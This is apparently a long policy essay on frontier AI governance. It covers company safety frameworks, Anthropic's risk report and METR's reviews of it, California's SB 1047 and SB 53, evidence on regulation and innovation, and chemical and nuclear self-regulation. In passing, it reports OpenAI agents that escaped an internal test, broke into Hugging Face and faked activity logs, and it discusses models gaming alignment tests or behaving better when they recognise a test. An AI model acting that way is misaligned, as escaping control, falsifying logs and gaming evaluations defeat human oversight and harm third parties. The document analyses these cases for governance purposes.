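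Many of the promises were also too vague to break. Most frameworks said a company "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and often did not say who would make the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risk against what competitors were doing, which the researchers warn could lower standards across the industry. On the risk of losing control of AI, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

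The low totals should be read with some caution. SaferAI helped write the standard it applied, and comparing a young industry with nuclear power is bound to produce low marks. The researchers scored only what the documents contain, so the totals could be too low for companies that do more than they write down and too high for companies that ignore their own policies. They scored Anthropic before it dropped its promise to pause.

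### Low risk from a model that is not capable enough

In the third version of its policy, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks from all its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses, among other things, whether a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment.

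Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed that its filters for chemical and biological weapons had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. The report led Anthropic to admit an embarrassing failure, which is an argument for such reports, but the company had been relying on a partly missing safeguard for those eleven months.

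METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, examined the misalignment argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments, but none of their conclusions.

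Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in giving the models good goals. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

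It matters a great deal *why* the risk is low. A catastrophe of this kind requires a misaligned model that is capable enough to do the damage and safeguards that fail to stop it, so the overall risk is roughly the product of three probabilities. Here are two invented companies that start with the same risk:

| Model | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
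| Company A, today | 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.005% |
| Company A, next model | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| Company B, today | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 0.005% |
| Company B, next model | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | 0.01% |

Both companies can truthfully report a risk of one in 20,000 today. Company A is safe because its model is weak. When its next model is stronger, its risk grows 200 times even if the company is just as careful, while Company B's risk only doubles. Company B is not completely secure, since new training can change a model's goals, as the o3 experiment on reward-seeking showed. But it has learned something about making models safe that may help with the next one.

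METR's review places Anthropic closer to company A. Limits on capabilities can disappear quickly, because AI companies work harder to increase capabilities than to do anything else. A safety argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest network would have been correct for that model but useless for GPT-6 Astra.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone can yet do much better. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Anthropic's report also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, the model family being assessed.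 Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure becomes a weaker remedy when the system under oversight can game its evaluation or takes part in the oversight.

Even whether a model has crossed a threshold can be disputed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that models will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

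For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more of Anthropic's private data than the October reviewers had. METR says it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave the public to take METR's word for a judgment that METR describes as very uncertain.

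## California's frontier AI bills and what regulation does to innovation

California lawmakers have tried twice to hold AI companies accountable in court for their safety rules, both times with a bill written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024, after much of the industry predicted that it would drive AI developers out of the state. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

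### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than $10^{26}$ operations in training, about 300 times as many as GPT-3. A company that adapted someone else's model came under the bill only if it spent more than $10 million doing so, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

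Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check every year that the developer was complying.

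The bill required "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, so courts would have decided how much testing was enough. A court could have considered whether a company's protocol was worse than those of companies with similar models. This would have given Amodei's "race to the top" some legal force, because one company's good practices could have become evidence against a careless competitor.

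If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also sue for damages, which might be much higher after a large accident.

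### Predictions of an exodus

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic demands on open-source developers. Meta had a point about open models, since the duty of care extended to some modified copies and Meta cannot control a model after people download it. But the shutdown requirement applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

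Google and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long letters, and The Markup (2024) reported the industry's warning that SB 1047 would endanger open-source AI and start-ups. The venture capital trade association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (NVCA, 2024) predicted that the bill would damage California's economy and American leadership in AI. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would reach start-ups because the threshold could change. The final text would have let a state agency change the number of operations in the threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so this fear seems exaggerated.

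Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He also argued that a company could not avoid the law by leaving California, as Fortune (2024) reported. That addresses the prediction that companies would move their offices, but not Zoe Lofgren's warning that they might "simply not release models in California". Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, wrote this in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Her example was Meta, which had recently decided not to release advanced models that handle both text and images in Europe, a larger market than California.

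OpenAI argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. In its letter, it cited President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence of progress, but President Trump revoked that order five months later. By the autumn of 2026, the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted.

Anthropic changed its position as the bill changed. In July 2024 it offered support only if Wiener amended the bill, because it thought the state should punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe rather than prescribe precautions in advance. Wiener then narrowed the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, replaced a planned new regulator with a small board, and removed the threat of prosecution for perjury. In August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was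 not certain. The bill passed the state Senate 29 to 9. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Wiener's office, quotes him as saying that innovation and safety "can go hand in hand".

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave different reasons from most of the industry's. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller and more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of how people would use a model. He mentioned the danger of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

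The size argument seems unlikely to have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in how little it requires. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz argued that even SB 1047 mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That description fits SB 53 better, since SB 1047 would also have forbidden some releases.

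### A law based on companies' own promises

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, which proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that acting early risks entrenching rules that do not work, while waiting risks serious harm, so the state should first make companies produce evidence. SB 53 followed this approach.

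| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million | Over $10^{26}$ operations |
| Who has the full duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed if the company publishes a report on the model |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
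| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also requires summaries of the developer's risk assessments when it releases a model, and confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. The confidential summaries matter because companies now use models they have not released. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. When OpenAI staff anonymously revealed the Superalignment team's missing computing power in 2024, they had no such law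 to protect them.

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary framework enforceable, but the company still writes it. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, and nothing in the law required it to keep that promise. The law may even encourage companies to make vague promises, because the state can more easily punish them for breaking precise ones.

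The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine would not have persuaded the hypothetical company described earlier to run its $100 million test. A lawsuit might hurt the company more than the fine by worrying customers and investors.

Late amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill, while two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The advocacy group ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should go further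 and forbid companies to release models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

### SB 53's first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The group could not sue because only the Attorney General can do so under the law.

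A more serious test came in the summer, when OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing in August, a state emergency official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting to the state. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. These three are injury or death after the theft of a model, injury or death after loss of control of a model, and a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

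The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so it is at least arguable that this category applies. The category excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill, not their honesty. LawAI, a legal research organisation, concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the laws of California, New York or Illinois required a report.

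Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's definition of a safety incident included models acting without a user's request and the failure of important technical controls. Nobody had to be hurt, but the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. Supporters also think yearly audits might have found the weakness beforehand, but nobody can check that now.

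In September 2026 Mission Local reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the break-in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, had said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first summary of them, with names removed, is due in January 2027.

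OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Companies rarely ask for a stricter version of a law that is badly hurting their business. A large company may also welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, as Vance warned, but SB 53 places its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

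The law's direct cost is probably low, because most of the companies it covers already published frameworks and test results. The law describes publishing a framework as existing industry practice. The new expenses are mostly for lawyers, record-keeping and reports to the state, and little public information is available about how much companies spend on them.

Companies have not obviously slowed down either. Since January 2026, Anthropic has released Fable 5, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has had no obvious trouble raising money. In July, KQED still described OpenAI as based in San Francisco. The longest interruption to a major product came from the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5, which was unrelated to SB 53.

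This record is too short to show that SB 53 is harmless to innovation. AI investment has been growing so fast that it would hide a moderate effect. If investment would have doubled without the law and the law reduced it by 5%, it would still have grown by 90%, and nobody would have noticed the difference. There is also no good comparison group, because the law covers nearly all the leading American developers. A year without an exodus does not test the predictions about SB 1047 either, since they concerned a law that could have blocked a release. The record also does not show that SB 53 has prevented an accident.

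Other states have copied or extended the law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which Senator Scott Wiener's office describes as the first state law to require outside safety auditors. Two newer California laws deal with auditors but do not require developers to have audits. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 813 creates a group of state-approved auditors whom companies may hire, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors from 2029.

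Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to consider some of what he had vetoed, including a way to shut models down. The resulting recommendations, published in November, include state safety standards, compulsory independent oversight and a power to order an emergency shutdown. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a member of his administration calls safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin". The recommendations would test that idea much better than SB 53 does, but they are not law.

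### What Europe's privacy law did to apps and start-ups

The best-measured case of a technology law reducing innovation is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to apply in May 2018. It limits how organisations, from lone app developers to Google, collect and use personal data, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue.

Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by about half. Using a model of the long-run market, they estimated that GDPR reduced the value users got from apps by about a third.

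Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the loss of a third of all apps sounds worse than it was. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. If one app in a thousand becomes popular and the number of launches drops from 100,000 to 50,000, users lose about 50 popular apps along with many bad ones. The study measured what users lost but not the value of the privacy they gained. It also relies heavily on comparing the store before and after May 2018, so other changes in the store may explain part of the fall in new apps.

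*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to American start-ups, European ones made fewer deals and raised less money in each. In an early version of the study, the estimated declines were about 18% in the number of deals and 40% in the average amount raised. These are short-run effects, and investors may have delayed some deals until they understood the law.

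### When rules lead to inventions

The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that pollution is often a sign of waste, and that companies overlook ways of saving money until a rule makes them look. For this to work, they wrote, the rule should set a demanding goal and let companies choose how to reach it.

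Economists later divided this "Porter hypothesis" into three claims. The weak version is that regulation encourages inventions that help companies comply. The narrow version is that flexible rules encourage more invention than rules that prescribe a particular technology. The strong version is that the inventions save companies more than the regulation costs them.

*Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) found that American manufacturing industries spent more on research after their environmental compliance costs rose, but did not produce noticeably more patents. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie et al., 2011) surveyed about 4,200 factories in seven countries and found strong support for the weak version, some support for the narrow version, and none for the strong version. Regulated factories did innovate, but the gains did not cover the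 cost of the regulation.

There is also good evidence that regulation need not displace other inventions. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared companies covered by the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it. The market increased low-carbon patents among covered companies by as much as 10% without reducing their other patents.

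For AI, the weak version would mean that safety rules produce better safety technology. Carvão predicted this for catastrophic risk, and the evidence from pollution supports it reasonably well. The strong version would mean that safety rules pay for themselves, as some people seem to suggest when they say that safety and innovation do not conflict. The evidence for the strong version is much weaker.

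SB 53 meets Porter's condition that companies be free to choose their methods, but not his condition that regulation set a demanding goal. SB 1047 set such a goal by requiring that a release not carry an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but nobody could measure whether a company had met it. AI companies have no instruments for catastrophic risk comparable to those that measure a factory's sulphur emissions.

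### From a million apps to a handful of companies

The GDPR studies apply only partly to frontier AI. The privacy law hurt small developers badly because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That would ruin most app developers, but it is 1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of SB 53's requirements and 0.05% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. It is also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so it is unlikely to keep a new competitor out.

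Regulatory thresholds can discourage companies from growing. In France, many labour regulations begin when a company has 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that companies just below that size were less likely to innovate, and estimated that the regulations reduced innovation across the economy by 5% to 6%. An AI developer with revenue of $490 million, just below SB 53's threshold, has less reason to stop growing than those companies, because complying with the law would cost it little compared with what it could earn from a successful model.

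Losing customers to a rival during a delay usually burdens a frontier company more than paperwork does. The studies of apps and start-ups do not measure that burden, so they provide little evidence about a law like SB 1047 or the November recommendations, under which an official or a judge might stop a release.

Legal uncertainty can affect large companies too. When Meta kept its new models out of Europe in 2024, it blamed unpredictable European regulation. Its dispute with the authorities was over using personal data for training. Meta could easily afford to comply with a clear rule. Its decision is the best reason to think Lofgren's warning was plausible, and a good reason to write safety rules that companies can understand before they release a model.

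Researchers will also find it much harder to measure the effects of frontier AI laws. Janssen and colleagues had data on millions of apps, but there are perhaps ten frontier developers, and one company's good or bad year could change the result. Start-ups that build products on these models could suffer if developers released fewer of them, but that effect would be hard to separate from everything else happening in the industry.

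### Overriding state laws and postponing European ones

Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to get the federal government to override them. In 2025 Congress considered including a moratorium on state AI regulation in President Trump's spending package, as Government Technology reported, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

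The order argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies, especially start-ups, in competing with China. This argument is reasonable for laws on how businesses use AI, many of which apply to small companies. It is weaker for frontier safety laws, which apply to a few rich companies and have much the same requirements. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's ordinary one. If states begin to require different audits, the duplication will become more expensive. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reports in place of its own, but a federal override without such a rule would remove the constraint.

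*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, supports compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. This view is common among people who worry about overregulation, and it is an argument for laws like SB 53, which the campaign against state laws could eliminate.

The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" AI. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delays them until December 2027 for systems such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). The European Commission had argued that companies, particularly small ones, would face unnecessary costs if the duties began before the technical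 standards for complying were ready.

That is a good argument against enforcing an unclear rule, and Meta's decision in 2024 shows that the harm can be real. But the delay does not cover the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, so it is little evidence of whether frontier safety rules hold companies back. The delay mostly harms job and loan applicants, who will wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

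## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

SB 53 lets each AI company write its own safety rules. An industry can also write one set of rules for all its members and enforce those rules itself. City Journal's essay proposed a body to do this for AI, with powers granted by Congress. American chemical and nuclear power companies both set up self-regulation programmes after disasters had damaged their reputations.

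### A chemical programme without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and polls found that only people living within a few miles of a chemical plant distinguished between companies. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded by making the Responsible Care programme a condition of membership.

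Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, worker safety, emergencies and the handling of products, but did not specify how much a company had to achieve. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the rules but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

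A shared reputation gives companies a reason to create a programme like this, but not necessarily a reason to comply with it. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and a disaster at any of them would cost the industry $20 billion in lost business, divided equally. Each company can spend $100 million on a precaution that makes a disaster two percentage points less likely. One company's precaution saves the industry

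$$0.02 \times \$20\text{ billion} = \$400\text{ million},$$

but only $40 million of that goes to the company that paid. If all ten take the precaution, each spends $100 million and gains about $400 million. Yet each would do better still by letting the other nine pay, since skipping its own precaution saves it $100 million and costs it $40 million. The agreement holds only if cheating costs a company at least another $60 million, through fines, higher insurance premiums or expulsion. Responsible Care had almost nothing of the kind.

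### More pollution, fewer accidents

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants of about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that plants file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

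Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than non-members when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within the same company or plant, but that method relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Neither method showed that membership helped. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that Responsible Care had not caused.

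A comparison like this can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If the companies that find it hardest to cut pollution are the most eager to join, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. Their earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

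They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase amounts to nearly four years of lost progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. If Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the estimate could be wrong.

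The same two economists got a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. After adjusting for differences between the plants and for companies' choice to join, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the estimate was only 0.66.

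The smaller estimate is easier to believe. The slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The larger estimate implies that members would have had 4.3 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. That estimate also met only the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance. But even 0.66 fewer accidents would save about $180 million a year.

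Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the two findings by looking at who gains. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, raises its insurance costs and exposes it to lawsuits, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention. Cutting pollution usually takes expensive new equipment. The law did not restrict some of the chemicals, so companies often saved nothing by emitting less of them. Members seem to have done the part of the programme that was good for business. AI companies have similar incentives, because customers pay mainly for their own safety.

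### What outside certification changed

In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 plants run by the chemical association's members. It asked nine questions about safety and environmental policies, which the association's programme required the plants to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association gradually added checks, and from 1996 staff from other companies reviewed each member's management. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that when the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

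Members of the programme had been grading themselves, so from 2005 they had to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants with those from other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect, though serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest one.

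The most likely reason for the result on pollution is that auditors certified a company's management practices, which can be sound even if its plants emit as much as before. Li and colleagues suggest that auditors did little to prevent accidents because companies already had good reasons to follow the safety rules. They also found no significant safety benefit from membership between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because non-members had caught up.

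The White House accord of September 2026 asks AI companies to hire outside auditors. Auditors who check only whether a company followed its own procedures may do little to make its models safer.

### How nuclear companies police each other

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict federal ones, and two months later the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the classic account of what followed, Joseph Rees writes that each company had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards, executives came to see their companies as hostages of each other, because an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin them all.

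The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling and described its inspections in a 2011 report. Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry and could not come from the company being inspected. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the site watching people work, and one or two more weeks writing and reviewing their report.

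INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. The public never saw the grades, but once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant serious operational problems and led to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. Companies with good plants also lent staff to companies with bad ones.

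The grades affected costs as well as pride. Nuclear companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charged lower premiums to the plants with the best grades. It would probably have stopped covering any company that left INPO, but no company ever left. INPO also told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems at plants, and the NRC could close those plants.

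INPO needed that last power at Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and meetings and wrote increasingly worried letters, but the company's response did not satisfy it. Peer pressure alone was not enough, but INPO's concerns eventually prompted the NRC to shut the plant. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for reopening it, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

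The industry's record improved. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* gives figures that INPO's chief executive presented to the oil-spill commission in 2010. A typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and 91% by 2010. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at each reactor to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of what it had been.

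These numbers are good evidence that safety can be compatible with productivity. An emergency shutdown is a warning sign, and it also stops the plant from selling electricity. Recovering from even a simple one now costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive, so a reactor with seven a year would lose about $70 million. The numbers are weaker evidence that safety is compatible with innovation, because the companies were getting more out of reactors they had already built. The oil-spill commission thought the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the industry from expanding for more than three decades.

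It is also hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every company joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and asked whether an organisation can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Most later assessments are still favourable. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that INPO defies the usual expectations of a private regulator funded by the companies it oversees. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the industry "an unusually effective case" of self-regulation, but stresses that federal regulators provide an important check.

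The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. One of its examples was a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. In 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market, the agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

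### Checking the conditions against frontier AI

King later named some of the features that successful programmes share in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. They include impartial checks and some outside power to discipline members, such as the threat of regulation. Together with the two industries' histories, this suggests four conditions:

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
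|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after Three Mile Island | Partial, since companies also compete on safety |
| Visible performance | Companies graded themselves until outsiders certified their management | Rivals inspected each plant and saw its grade | No agreed measure |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused in the programme's first decade | Insurance costs, executives' jobs, reports to the regulator | No industry body with comparable powers |
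| Regulator behind the programme | Enforced the law, not the programme | Could shut a plant | No federal licensing, small fines in California |

AI has a clear advantage over nuclear power because about ten frontier developers should find it easier to watch each other than 26 nuclear companies did. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, think bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum could play an important part in safety, and draw lessons for them from nuclear power and aviation. AI companies may also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the whole AI industry would suffer if one company caused a disaster like Three Mile Island.

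But nuclear companies had little to gain from a competitor's troubles, because government regulation limited competition between them, as King and Lenox note. Nuclear companies lend each other their best engineers. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to do the same, because they compete for the same customers and researchers, partly on safety, as the "race to the top" assumes. RAND also cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation will make AI companies secure enough. A company that cares mainly about the industry's reputation can also try to change what people think of AI instead of making it safer.

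Safety performance is much harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power. In the 1980s, a hundred reactors with seven emergency shutdowns each would have produced 700 warnings a year, nearly all harmless and easy to count. AI companies have incidents too, but no settled way of deciding which ones matter, as the dispute over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in showed. No one can yet grade models from 1 to 5 on how likely they are to escape human control. A model may also recognise a test and behave better, whereas a reactor's cooling system works the same way whether or not inspectors are watching.

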